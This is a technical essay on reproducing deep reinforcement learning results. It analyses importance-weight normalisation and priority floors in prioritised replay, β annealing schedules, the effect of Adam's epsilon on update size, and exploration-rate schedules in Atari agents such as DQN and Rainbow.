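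Despite its name, Tianshou's weight_norm switch controls only the second of two normalisation steps, the division by the minibatch maximum. The code first divides each sampling weight by the lowest priority it has ever recorded, whether the switch is on or off. That lowest priority never resets, even after its transition has left the buffer, and the code doesn't raise it to the power α as it does the other priorities. With the switch on, the first division doesn't affect the final weights, because dividing by the minibatch maximum cancels any common factor.

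With normalisation switched off, Tianshou's built-in floor of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ has a large effect on the weights. Once the program has recorded a single error of zero, a transition with an error of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.002 at α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, whereas the plain formula gives about 0.62 in the worked example. A user who switched normalisation off to get the plain formula would therefore train with gradients about 300 times too small.

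### How one transition sets the scale of every update

Under buffer-wide scope, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Write q_i = p_i^α for the sampling weight of transition i, so that P(i) = q_i / Σ_k q_k. The importance weight before normalisation is

w_i = (N · q_i / Σ_k q_k)^(−β)

The largest weight belongs to the transition with the smallest sampling weight, q_min. Dividing one by the other cancels N and the sum, which leaves

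w_i / w_max = (q_min / q_i)^β

The normalised weight of every transition therefore depends on the least important transition in the buffer. The same factor appears in Fujimoto and colleagues' theorem on the loss that prioritised replay minimises. The scale of that loss is proportional to the smallest |δ| in the buffer, raised to the power αβ. The theorem assumes no floor, so a single error of zero would reduce the loss to zero.

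With a floor, the scale depends on ε_p. The table gives the normalised weight of a transition with an error of 0.5 when α = 0.6, the code adds the floor before applying the exponent, and at least one transition in the buffer has a recorded error of zero.

| Priority floor ε_p | Weight at β = 0.4 | Weight at β = 1 | Reduction as β rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005 | 0.0000015 | 3,100-fold |
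| 10⁻⁶ | 0.043 | 0.0004 | 113-fold |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.095 | 4-fold |

Raising the floor from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 makes the gradient from this transition about 9 times larger early in training, when β = 0.4, and about 250 times larger at the end, when β = 1. The increase is almost the same for any transition whose error is well above both floors, because it comes from the ratio of the floors and is roughly 10,000^(αβ). An optimiser such as Adam can cancel part of this increase when it converts the gradient into a parameter update.

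The low scale can also last a long time. In the worked example, a transition at a floor of 10⁻⁶ has about a 1% chance of being replayed again, so it usually stays at the floor until new data overwrites it, which can take a million agent steps, or 250,000 updates.

If no recorded error is exactly zero, the smallest error in the buffer and the floor together set the scale of the weights. With a floor of 10⁻⁶ and a smallest error of 10⁻⁵, the weight at β = 1 is 0.0016, four times the figure in the table. A very low floor therefore makes the size of all updates depend on the smallest error and jump whenever that error changes. With a floor of 0.01 the scale is much steadier, because all errors far below 0.01 give nearly the same priority.

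### What minibatch scope changes

If the code takes the maximum over the minibatch, a transition at the floor affects the scale only when it is drawn. A single transition at a floor of 10⁻⁶ would appear in about one in 25 million minibatches, and a standard run of 50 million agent steps has only 12.5 million minibatches. Even if a tenth of the buffer had a recorded error of zero, only one minibatch in 250 would contain such a transition. In such a minibatch, the other 31 transitions would have very small weights, and at β = 1 the network would learn almost nothing from them.

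With a floor of 0.01, it matters much less whether the maximum is taken over the minibatch or the buffer. If a tenth of the buffer had a recorded error of zero, nearly two thirds of minibatches would include at least one such transition, and the largest weight in those minibatches would equal the largest in the buffer. A replicator who doesn't know which maximum a paper used therefore risks less when the floor is high.

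Minibatch scope also has a drawback, because a transition's weight depends on the others drawn with it. With a floor of 10⁻⁶, the earlier transition with an error of 0.5 has a weight of 0.68 at β = 0.4 and 0.38 at β = 1 if the smallest recorded error in its minibatch is 0.1. If the smallest is 0.001, the weights are 0.23 and 0.024. The transition's influence can therefore differ between minibatches by a factor of 3 early in training and 16 at the end.

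Normalising within each minibatch also leaves the correction incomplete, even at β = 1. With a minibatch of one, the only weight is also the largest, so it is always 1 and β has no effect. In a minibatch of 32, the correction works well among transitions that the code draws often. A very rare transition, however, needs a weight far above the others to make up for its rarity, and the code can only give it a weight of 1 and shrink the other weights in that minibatch. Normalising by the largest weight in the whole buffer keeps the proportions right across all minibatches, but the resulting scale may be tiny.

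In rank-based prioritised replay, normalising by the largest weight in the minibatch gives nearly the same result as normalising by the largest in the buffer. Schaul and colleagues divide the ranking into 32 segments of equal total probability and draw one transition from each. With α = 0.7 and a full buffer, the last segment covers roughly the lowest-ranked tenth of the transitions, whose priorities are all similar. Every minibatch includes one of them, so its largest weight is always within about 7% of the largest in the buffer. The proportional version also splits the total probability into equal ranges, but its tree doesn't sort transitions by priority, so a minibatch may contain no low-priority transitions.

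### The fourfold cut in learning rate

Schaul and colleagues point out in an appendix that the divisor grows as β approaches 1, which shrinks the average update much as a falling learning rate would. The strength of this effect depends on settings that they don't report. The table above implies that, under buffer-wide scope, the reduction for an error of 0.5 is 4-fold with a floor of 0.01 and 113-fold with a floor of 10⁻⁶.

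The average weight is easier to work out for the rank-based version, because there is no floor to guess. For a large buffer, it is close to (1 − α) / (1 − α + αβ). At α = 0.7, this gives 0.46 when β is 0.5, the starting value for this version, and 0.30 when β reaches 1, so the average falls by only about a third during training.

Schaul and colleagues also openly cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, from 0.00025 to 0.0000625, because prioritised replay picks transitions with large errors and so produces larger gradients. They had tried the full rate, a half, a quarter and an eighth on only a few games, eight according to the main text, though the appendix lists seven. They say the learning rate was the only existing hyperparameter they needed to adjust.

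The quartered learning rate, 0.0000625, was tuned for the paper's own normalisation and floor. A replicator who copies it but takes the maximum over a different set of transitions may get a much smaller or larger gradient than it was tuned for. The reduced rate also complicates the headline comparison, in which the proportional version raised Double DQN's median human-normalised score from 111% to 128%. The uniform baseline kept the full learning rate, and the paper reports no score for uniform replay at a quarter of it.

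In an appendix experiment on a few games, Schaul and colleagues compared uniform replay with two rank-based agents, one fully corrected (β = 1 throughout training) and the other with no importance weights. The fully corrected agent learned more slowly at first than the uncorrected one, but it was less likely to settle too early on a poor strategy and sometimes finished with a better score. On average it also beat uniform replay.

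The two prioritised agents differed in learning rate as well as in β. The fully corrected agent used the full rate and the uncorrected one used a quarter of it. Under the formula above, the average weight at β = 1 and α = 0.7 is 0.30, so before the optimiser acts, the effective rates are close, at 0.30 of the full rate for the corrected agent and 0.25 for the uncorrected one. At that stage the comparison is fairer than it looks. However, DQN's optimiser, RMSProp, divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, which can undo a small average weight but not a lower learning rate.

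Importance weights may be useful partly because they make steps smaller. Schaul and colleagues argue that a large step can be disruptive in a neural network, because the gradient is reliable only near the current parameters. With the weights, the agent takes many small steps on a high-error transition and recomputes the gradient each time.

Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) reported results consistent with this argument in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*. They trained small networks to predict values in a chain of 50 states with a reward at the far end. With a simplified prioritised replay that had no importance weights, the prediction error rose early in training before it fell. The error did not rise this way with the full method, and they suggest that the weights helped by limiting updates from transitions that the agent replays too often. But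 the full method also used a priority exponent of 0.6 and drew a small share of transitions uniformly, and either could have contributed. In their control tasks, where the agent also had to choose actions, neither version consistently beat uniform replay.

### Annealing β or fixing it

In the proportional version, Schaul and colleagues increased β linearly from 0.4 to 1 over the course of training. They hypothesised that a biased average does little harm while the agent's behaviour and targets are still changing, and that accuracy matters most near convergence. For the variant built on plain DQN, they used no importance weights, and therefore no normalisation. They instead lowered α from 0.5 to 0, so that sampling became uniform by the end of training. That agent's median score over 49 games was 106%, against 48% for DQN.

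A DQN agent that programmers at Google Research built on the Dopamine library fixes β at 0.5 and divides the importance weights by the largest weight in the minibatch. According to a comment in the code, the programmers compared a fixed 0.5 with the schedule from 0.4 to 1 on Asterix, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and the fixed value seemed to do better on all but Pong. A Rainbow agent on the code-hosting site GitVerse contains the same comment.

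This evidence is useful but thin, because the comment gives no scores, number of runs or length of training. The agent also computes priorities differently from the original, using the square root of the Huber loss. For errors below 1, that square root is proportional to |δ|, so the exponent of 0.5 in the code acts like α = 1, and a β that suits this agent may not suit one with α = 0.6. The comparison also doesn't show why the fixed value did better. As β rises, the estimates become less biased but the updates also shrink, so the advantage of a fixed β might come entirely from larger steps late in training. To separate the effect of bias from that of step size, an experimenter could raise the learning rate along with β so that the average weight times the learning rate stays constant.

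According to another comment in the same file, leaving 1/N out of the power β made no difference to performance. It couldn't have, because 1/N^β is common to all the weights and cancels when the code divides by the largest one.

A replicator is unlikely to learn from a paper that β was fixed. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) includes a table of seven settings, such as the exploration rate and the rule for ending an episode, for which the library's defaults differ from those of published agents. The table does not mention β, although the library's version of Rainbow includes prioritised replay.

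### What happens to the schedule in a shorter run

Annealing β also requires choosing how many steps the schedule lasts, and a replicator with less computing power than DeepMind will probably train for fewer steps. Some programs match the schedule's length to that of the training run. In Stable Baselines, the setting for the schedule's length defaults to None, and code of the same design shown by Snyk replaces None with the total number of training steps. Panahi and colleagues also raised β from 0.4 to 1 over all of training, which lasted 80,000 or 100,000 steps in their chain experiments.

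Other programs raise β over a fixed length. According to rlpyt's *Deep Q-Learning Implementations*, that library's default is 50 million steps, the length of the standard Atari run in agent steps. PFRL raises β to 1 over 200,000 minibatches. At one update every four agent steps, that is 800,000 agent steps, or 1.6% of the standard run. The quickest rise is in *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab* (2025), a hospital scheduling study whose agent adds 0.0001 to β each time it samples. At that rate β would go from 0.4 to 1 in 6,000 minibatches.

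The next table gives the value of β at the end of two shorter runs under these rules, assuming β starts at 0.4 and the agent updates its network every four steps.

| Schedule | After 100,000 agent steps | After 10 million agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the run | 1 | 1 |
| 50 million agent steps | 0.401 | 0.52 |
| 200,000 minibatches | 0.475 | 1 |
| 0.0001 per minibatch | 1 | 1 |

A paper could describe all four rules as "β annealed from 0.4 to 1". In the 100,000-step run, the first two produce very different updates. With buffer-wide scope and a floor of 10⁻⁶, a transition with an error of 0.5 finishes with a weight of 0.0004 under the first rule and 0.043 under the second, which is more than 100 times as large.

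To check an early stretch of a published learning curve, a replicator should keep the β schedule at its original length, because the original agent also had a β close to 0.4 at that point. To train a complete agent in fewer steps, it makes more sense to shorten the schedule so that β still reaches 1 at the end, as Schaul and colleagues intended. The step size then shrinks over far fewer updates, so a learning rate that worked over 50 million steps may need retuning.

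## Adam's epsilon and the size of each update

The loss and the importance weight determine a parameter's gradient, but the optimiser also affects how far the parameter moves. Adam divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, which cancels most changes of scale, but ε_A limits this cancelling. A mistake that makes every gradient 250 times too small may have almost no effect when ε_A is 10⁻⁸, the value Kingma and Ba suggest, but can nearly stop learning when ε_A is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, as in Rainbow.

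### Large and small gradients

Suppose a parameter has the same positive gradient g at every update. Adam's two corrected averages then give m̂ = g and √v̂ = g, so each step has the size

η · g / (g + ε_A)

If g is much larger than ε_A, the fraction is close to 1 and the parameter moves by about the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. If g is much smaller than ε_A, the step is close to (η / ε_A) · g. Adam then behaves like momentum SGD, which follows a running average of the gradient without dividing by its size. The learning rate of this SGD is η / ε_A, so halving ε_A has the same effect as doubling η. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) also derives the momentum SGD limit.

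The table gives the step for three gradients and three values of ε_A.

| Gradient g | ε_A = 10⁻⁸ | ε_A = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | ε_A = 1.5 × 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.00 η | 0.99 η | 0.40 η |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 η | 0.40 η | 0.0066 η |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 η | 0.0066 η | 0.000067 η |

With the smallest constant, a parameter with a gradient of 10⁻² and one with a gradient of 10⁻⁶ move almost the same distance. With Rainbow's constant, the first moves about 150 times as far as the second, and with the largest constant, it moves about 6,000 times as far.

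Real gradients fluctuate, and the fluctuations increase √v̂. If a gradient has a mean of 10⁻⁵ and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁴, then √v̂ is about 10⁻⁴. The average step is 0.1 η at an ε_A of 10⁻⁸ and 0.04 η at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. The larger ε_A reduces the step by 60%, the same reduction as for a steady gradient of 10⁻⁴, even though the mean is ten times smaller. A replicator can therefore predict the effect of ε_A by comparing it with the typical size of individual gradients, not with their average.

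A single network can show both kinds of behaviour at once. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) measured √v in a small language model trained with an ε_A of 10⁻⁶. Depending on the other settings, √v was at or below ε_A for 40% to 71% of the parameters in the layer that represents the input words, and for 38% to 63% of those in the output layer.

Adam also takes time to cancel a change in the scale of the gradients. With the usual β₁ and β₂, m averages roughly the last ten gradients and v the last thousand squared gradients. If a program normalises importance weights over the whole buffer, all the weights, and with them the gradients, could suddenly become four times as large when the last transition with a recorded error of zero drops out. At an ε_A of 10⁻⁸, the steps would grow to about 3.2 times their usual size within 25 updates and take about 3,000 updates to return to it. At a much larger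 ε_A, the steps would stay nearly four times their usual size.

### When importance weights change the step

The choice of priority floor can change gradient sizes by a factor of about 250 when the program normalises importance weights over the whole buffer. The next table shows the effect on a parameter whose steady gradient falls by that factor, from 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁷.

| ε_A | Step before the cut | Step after the cut | Reduction |
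|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 1.00 η | 0.98 η | 2% |
| 10⁻⁷ (TensorFlow's default) | 1.00 η | 0.80 η | 20% |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ (Rainbow) | 0.40 η | 0.0027 η | 150-fold |
| 3.125 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.24 η | 0.0013 η | 190-fold |

A replicator who normalises over the wrong set of transitions might therefore find that the mistake makes no difference in one program but stalls the agent in another. Rainbow is vulnerable to this problem because it combines prioritised replay with a fairly large ε_A. The weights also shrink as β rises, which Schaul and colleagues compared to a falling learning rate, but with an ε_A of 10⁻⁸ Adam would cancel most of that decline.

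Adam can cancel only a factor common to all the gradients. If one transition has a tenth the weight of another in the same minibatch, it still contributes a tenth as much per unit of error, because the program combines their gradients before Adam rescales the result. A small ε_A therefore leaves the correction for uneven sampling intact.

The Huber threshold can interact with ε_A in the same way. In their Atari experiments, Fujimoto and colleagues lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.01 when they switched from ordinary prioritised replay to LAP. With the ordinary form of the Huber loss, this reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's estimate from 0.5 to 0.01 for a transition with an error of 0.5. If a parameter's gradient also falls 50-fold, from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, its step falls 30-fold at Rainbow's ε_A but by only half a per cent at 10⁻⁸. Part of the difference between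 LAP and ordinary prioritised replay could therefore come from the effective step size.

### Summing the loss instead of averaging it

A program can add up the losses of the 32 transitions in a minibatch or take their mean. Under plain gradient descent, summing is equivalent to raising the learning rate 32-fold. Under Adam it is equivalent to dividing ε_A by 32. If the loss grows by a factor c, both m̂ and √v̂ grow by c, and the update becomes

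η · c · m̂ / (c · √v̂ + ε_A) = η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε_A / c)

With a summed loss, Rainbow's ε_A of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ therefore acts like 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. A parameter whose averaged gradient is 10⁻⁴ takes a step of 0.96 η instead of 0.40 η. Two programs can match in every setting listed in a paper and still differ in this way. They can also differ in whether they put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error. Omitting it is equivalent to halving ε_A.

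*Low-Precision Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same identity deliberately. It multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients do not round to zero in half-precision arithmetic, and multiplies ε_A by the same factor to leave the update unchanged. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports the problem outside reinforcement learning. Averaging over the batch made gradients so small that Adam's steps began to depend on the scale of the loss, so the researchers lowered ε_A to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰.

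The factor of 32 converts a sum into a mean and is not a rule for adjusting to a different minibatch size. If the loss is an average, increasing the minibatch from 32 to 64 transitions leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the gradient's standard deviation by a factor of about 1.4.

### Where 0.0003125 came from

The original DQN agent used RMSProp, and the DQN paper sets the optimizer's constant to 0.01. RMSProp adds this constant to the average squared gradient before taking the square root. When gradients are tiny, the denominator is therefore √0.01, or 0.1, so the constant corresponds to an ε_A of 0.1 rather than 0.01.

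C51, a 2017 successor to DQN that predicts a distribution of future rewards, uses Adam with an ε_A of 0.01/32, or 0.0003125. Dividing by 32 would convert a constant outside the square root from a summed loss to an averaged one. DQN's 0.01 is inside the root, where it is added to squared gradients, so it has to be divided by 32² instead. That gives 0.01/1,024, and its square root, 0.003125, is the closest equivalent of DQN's setting in Adam, ten times C51's ε_A. The match is rough because DQN's version of RMSProp also subtracts the square of the average gradient before taking the root.

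Later agents inherited C51's ε_A. *DeepMDP* (2019) uses it with a learning rate of 0.00025. *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues, 2021) uses a DQN agent from the Dopamine library with the same two settings. Rainbow's ε_A, 0.00015, is roughly half of C51's. Castro and colleagues comment in Dopamine's Rainbow configuration that the learning rate and ε_A differ from C51's.

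Data-efficient Rainbow, a version of Rainbow for the short Atari 100k benchmark, uses a higher learning rate but keeps the same ε_A. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019), which introduced the agent, reports that its developers did not try to tune the settings it shares with Rainbow, even though some may have large effects.

| Agent | η | ε_A | η / ε_A |
|---|---|---|---|
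| DQN with Adam, from Gogianu and colleagues | 0.00025 | 0.0003125 | 0.80 |
| Rainbow | 0.0000625 | 0.00015 | 0.42 |
| Data-efficient Rainbow | 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 0.67 |

Rainbow's learning rate is a quarter of the one in the first row, but its ε_A is also smaller, so its steps are about half as large for parameters with small gradients.

Constants for RMSProp are even harder to compare, since some libraries add them before taking the square root and others add them after. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) lists an ε_A of 0.00015 for Rainbow with Adam and a constant of 10⁻⁷ for Rainbow with RMSProp. The 10⁻⁷ corresponds to an ε_A of about 0.0003, twice the value for Adam, if the program adds it before the square root, but it is 1,500 times smaller than the value for Adam if the program adds it after.

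Adam has a milder ambiguity in where epsilon is added. *Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Adamski et al., 2018) describes the faster order of computation that TensorFlow uses, which adds epsilon to the uncorrected average. With the usual β₂, this makes epsilon act as if it were 32 times larger at the first update but only 1.26 times larger at the thousandth, so the difference is negligible for most of a standard Atari run.

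### Changing only epsilon in a DQN agent

Gogianu and colleagues began examining ε_A while studying spectral normalisation, which divides a layer's weights by the layer's spectral radius (ρ), the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Applying this to the next-to-last layer of DQN trained with Adam raised the median human-normalised score over 54 Atari games from 119% to 178%, and the mean from 358% to 720%. With RMSProp, the median rose only from 103% to 105%. C51 with spectral normalisation reached a median of 248%, above Rainbow's published 227%.

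Spectral normalisation is supposed to help by making the network's output change more smoothly with its input. They found only a weak link between smoothness and scores, and in some cases the normalised networks were less smooth than the unnormalised ones. They then looked at the updates, where normalising a layer roughly divides the gradients by ρ. Under Adam, this is equivalent to multiplying ε_A by ρ. Since ρ grows during training, spectral normalisation gradually raises the effective ε_A.

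To test this explanation, they trained DQN agents without normalising the network and multiplied ε_A by ρ throughout training. These agents gained most of the benefit of spectral normalisation, on average over four games and four network sizes. The agents also learned when the factor included the spectral radii of all the hidden layers, whereas normalising all those layers stopped the agent from learning.

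The experiment is unusually direct evidence that ε_A matters in a value-based agent, because the network and the loss stayed the same. But it used MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, because the full benchmark would have taken too much compute. The result may therefore not hold for full-size Atari agents. The experiment also tested a rising ε_A, so it doesn't show which fixed value is best.

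A larger sweep covered about 14,000 DQN agents on the same four games, with six network sizes and two seeds per configuration. For Adam, it varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00215 and ε_A from 0.00001 to 0.01. The ordinary agent did well only in a narrow range of combinations, and spectral normalisation widened that range. Gogianu and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning researchers usually set ε_A "rather high" without justifying it. Their results give reviewers reason to check any method that rescales weights or gradients, since its advantage might come from a change in the effective ε_A that could be made in the baseline without the method.

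### What transfers from a short run to a long one

Obando-Ceron and colleagues asked whether the best value of a hyperparameter stays the best when the agent, the game or the length of training changes. They studied 12 hyperparameters on 26 Atari games with five seeds each, about 108,000 training runs in total. Their two agents were data-efficient Rainbow and DrQ(ε), a variant of DQN for Atari 100k. The ε in DrQ(ε) stands for the exploration rate.

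They trained both agents in short runs of 100,000 agent steps and long runs of 40 million frames (10 million agent steps). A short run took two to four hours on one graphics processor and a long one took one to two days, so they tested fewer values in the long runs. Both agents had a default ε_A of 0.00015. The paper lists eight alternatives: 0.000003125, 0.00003125, 0.0003125, 0.003125, 0.03125, 0.3125, 0.5 and 1.

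To compare results across conditions, they devised a consistency score. They first rank a hyperparameter's values by final performance under each condition. Values with overlapping confidence intervals share the average of their ranks, so three values with completely overlapping intervals all rank 2. For each value, they take the difference between its highest and lowest rank across conditions and divide it by the number of values minus one. The score is the average of these results over all the values.

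An example from their appendix has two hyperparameters, each with three possible values, ranked in five games.

| Hyperparameter and value | Ranks in the five games | Largest difference | Divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, value 1 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| A, value 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, value 3 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B, value 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B, value 2 | 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
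| B, value 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |

A scores 2.5/3, or 0.83, and B scores 1/3, or 0.33. Despite the score's name, a high number means low consistency and a greater need to retune. One game can greatly affect the score. A's first value is the best in three of the five games, but it comes last in the fifth, which gives it the maximum difference.

A low score is harder to interpret. If all the confidence intervals overlap under every condition, all the ranks are equal and the score is zero, even though the experiment shows no reliable ordering. More seeds would narrow the intervals and could raise the score without any change in the agents. The score also doesn't measure how much a poor choice reduces performance.

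The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with scores below 0.5 for every hyperparameter. Batch size and update horizon (the number of reward steps in the target) had the highest scores in the long runs. The best values were least consistent across games. For DrQ(ε) in the long runs, a batch size of 4 was the best choice on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest and the worst on almost all the others.

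Many rankings also changed with the length of training. The most important hyperparameters to retune were ε_A and the update period, which is the number of agent steps between network updates.

| Setting | 100,000 agent steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| ε_A | Best values below 0.00015 | Best value given as 0.015 |
| Update period | 1 best, 6 poor | 6 much better than 1 |
| Update horizon | About 10 best | Lower values best, down to 1 for data-efficient Rainbow |
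| Width of convolutional layers | A quarter of the standard width worst | A quarter of the standard width best |

The best ε_A in the long runs was 0.015, which is 100 times the usual value, and both agents could benefit from such an increase. But 0.015 is not in the paper's list of tested values, where the nearest are 0.003125 and 0.03125. The update period of 6 is also missing from its list, as is a layer width of 768 that the paper reports as the best in several games. A replicator should treat 0.015 as a rough guide and test values on both sides of it.

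The paper plots the interquartile means for each ε_A only as curves, and an accompanying website breaks the results down by game. The text gives approximate gains for one game, Gopher. In long runs with data-efficient Rainbow, a high ε_A roughly doubled the score. Lowering the update horizon from 10 to 1 raised the score about 28-fold, and reducing the batch size from 32 to 4 raised it about 4.5-fold. Retuning ε_A can therefore be critical even if changing other hyperparameters improves the score more on a particular game.

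### Smaller steps or a different optimiser

Obando-Ceron and colleagues were surprised by the result for ε_A because people usually treat the constant as a safeguard against numerical errors. They suggest that rankings may change between short and long runs because the agent's data and targets keep changing during training. They also note that a high ε_A makes Adam behave more like SGD with momentum.

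A simpler explanation is that long runs need smaller updates. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁴, raising ε_A from 0.00015 to 0.015 shrinks each update 60-fold. The result for the update period fits this explanation, because an agent that updates every six steps of play also changes its network less per step. If small updates are all that matters, a lower learning rate should work as well as a higher ε_A.

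Two more long runs could help separate these explanations. The first would keep ε_A at 0.00015 and cut the learning rate until the average parameter change matched that of the run at 0.015. If it scored as well, smaller steps would be enough to explain the gain. The second would raise both η and ε_A 100-fold, leaving η / ε_A unchanged. Parameters with gradients far below 0.00015 would move as they did under the defaults, while those with larger gradients would take much bigger steps. If the gain remained, smaller steps could not be the cause.

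*Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) suggests that a lower learning rate is not always a substitute for a larger ε_A. The paper tested ε_A values of 10⁻⁸, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on simulated robot tasks. Larger values generally made the agent's actions more varied and tended to lower its returns. On the HalfCheetah task, reducing the learning rate at an ε_A of 10⁻⁸ mainly slowed learning and produced less variety than an ε_A of 1. The best combination of learning rate and ε_A differed between tasks. These results may not carry over to DQN, because the agents learn probabilities for actions directly instead of estimating values.

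### Large batches and language models

In an early comparison of ε_A values on Atari, Adamski and colleagues spread the training of an agent over 64 machines and averaged their gradients before each update. On Breakout, the agent learned faster with an ε_A of 10⁻⁸ than with 10⁻³, especially at the start. With the lower value, the full system reached 300 points in about 21 minutes. The advantage appeared only when each update used at least 512 samples, and on Pong the lower value slowed training.

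They suspected that averaging more samples made the gradients less noisy and let Adam adapt its step sizes more freely. Less noise also makes √v̂ smaller, so an ε_A of 10⁻³ restricts the step size more. Their agent was not a Q-learning agent, and its β₂ of 0.75 meant that v averaged only about the last four squared gradients, so the experiment is a useful warning about large batches but a poor guide to ε_A for DQN.

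Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning now use far lower values of ε_A. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports gradients between 10⁻¹⁸ and 10⁻⁵, most of them below 10⁻¹⁴, and warns that a common configuration with an ε_A of 10⁻⁸ can prevent convergence. Its developers chose 10⁻¹⁵ and lowered β₂. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, the lower ε_A increases the step from a millionth of η to 0.91 η. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also uses 10⁻¹⁵, citing *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023). In that earlier work, gradients in the largest models shrank to about 10⁻⁸, and lowering ε_A to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a model with 4.8 billion parameters. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) calls this problem epsilon underflow and recommends tuning the constant. *FAdam* (2024) reports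 that even lower values, such as 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻³⁰, sometimes made training diverge.

### Measuring the effect during training

A replicator can check how much ε_A matters in an agent by recording √v̂ for each layer at several points in training. If nearly every value is far above ε_A, small changes to ε_A should have little effect. If many values are near or below it, the step size depends on ε_A, the scale of the loss and the normalisation of importance weights, so the replicator has to match all three.

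At each update, the program can also calculate the step that another ε_A would have produced. This requires only a second division, because m and v don't depend on ε_A when the gradients are the same. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) does this while training a language model, to study the effect of raising ε_A from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴. But an agent trained with a different ε_A would soon have different parameters and therefore different gradients. For example, a parameter held back by a large ε_A might keep its error for longer, so its gradients would stay larger than those used in the calculation. In deep Q-learning, the agent's actions would also change, and so would the data in the buffer. The calculation can therefore help choose which values to test, but it can't replace the training runs.

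## Exploration schedules in training and in evaluation

Researchers choose how fast an agent's exploration rate, ε_x, falls during training, its final training value, and its value during evaluation, when they measure the agent's score. The training settings affect what goes into the replay buffer. The evaluation value doesn't affect learning, but changing it can change the same trained network's score. If a paper reports only "an exploration rate of 0.01", readers can't tell whether this is the final training value or the evaluation value.

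### How fast the rate falls

DQN starts with an ε_x of 1, which makes every action random, and lowers it to 0.1 over the first 4 million frames. Later variants such as C51 lower it to 0.01. Rainbow explores through noise in its network, but Hessel and colleagues also tested versions without this noise, in which ε_x fell to 0.01 in only 250,000 frames.

| Agent | Final ε_x | Length of the fall in frames | In agent steps | Random actions in a standard run |
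|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.1 | 4 million | 1 million | 5.45 million |
| C51 | 0.01 | 4 million | 1 million | 995,000 |
| Rainbow without noisy layers | 0.01 | 250,000 | 62,500 | 531,000 |
| Dopamine's version of Rainbow | 0.01 | 1 million | 250,000 | 624,000 |

The last column assumes that ε_x falls linearly and that training lasts 50 million agent steps. DQN takes most of its random actions after ε_x stops falling, because it still acts at random a tenth of the time. The speed at which ε_x falls matters mainly early in training. After a million frames, DQN still takes 78% of its actions at random, while Rainbow without noisy layers takes 1%. If a new agent learns faster in the first few million frames, part of its lead may therefore come from its exploration schedule.

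The last two rows should match, because Castro and colleagues note in Dopamine's configuration that its Rainbow settings follow the original paper. They converted two other settings correctly, turning 80,000 frames before learning into 20,000 agent steps, and 32,000 frames between target-network refreshes into 8,000 steps. But their exploration period is 250,000 agent steps, or 1 million frames, which is four times the published 250,000 frames. Someone may have copied the number without converting it, or the Rainbow paper may have given the wrong unit. A replicator can't tell which from the two papers, and should record the exploration period they choose in agent steps.

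The shape of the decay also matters. If ε_x falls from 1 to 0.01 over a million agent steps, a linear decay produces about 505,000 random actions, while a geometric decay, which lowers ε_x by the same percentage at each step, produces about 215,000. A paper could describe both as "annealed from 1 to 0.01".

An exploration schedule designed for a long run can be useless in a short one. At the end of an Atari 100k run, which lasts 100,000 agent steps, ε_x would still be 0.90 under a million-step linear schedule and 0.60 under Dopamine's 250,000-step schedule. Under the 62,500-step schedule, it would have reached 0.01 well before the end.

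*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (2023) compares training schedules on Pong while keeping evaluation the same. One agent's exploration rate, ε_x, fell geometrically from 1 to 0.01, and another's stayed at 0.1. Both took no random actions in testing, so any difference in scores had to come from training. On average over ten runs, the fixed-rate agent improved along a similar curve but more slowly. Since it ended with more exploration than the other agent, it probably progressed more slowly because it explored too little at the start. Pong is one of the easier Atari games, so the result is weak evidence about games with rare rewards.

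The best schedule may also depend on how the agent samples its replay buffer. In *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay*, Perkins, Escobar and Green (2025) trained small networks on CartPole, a simulation of balancing a pole on a moving cart. With uniform replay, the best of several schedules was an inverse decay, which drops steeply and then levels off. It earned a reward of nearly 300. With prioritised replay, the same schedule did "dreadfully", while linear, logarithmic and sinusoidal schedules gained about 100 points each. An experimenter who tuned the schedule under uniform replay before switching could have concluded that prioritisation was harmful. The result may not generalise, since CartPole has only two actions and four input numbers. Perkins and colleagues also warn that results varied widely from run to run, so chance alone could explain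 the reversal.

### What random actions do to a score

Researchers usually end an evaluation game after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play, if the agent has not lost by then. At four frames per decision, that allows 27,000 decisions.

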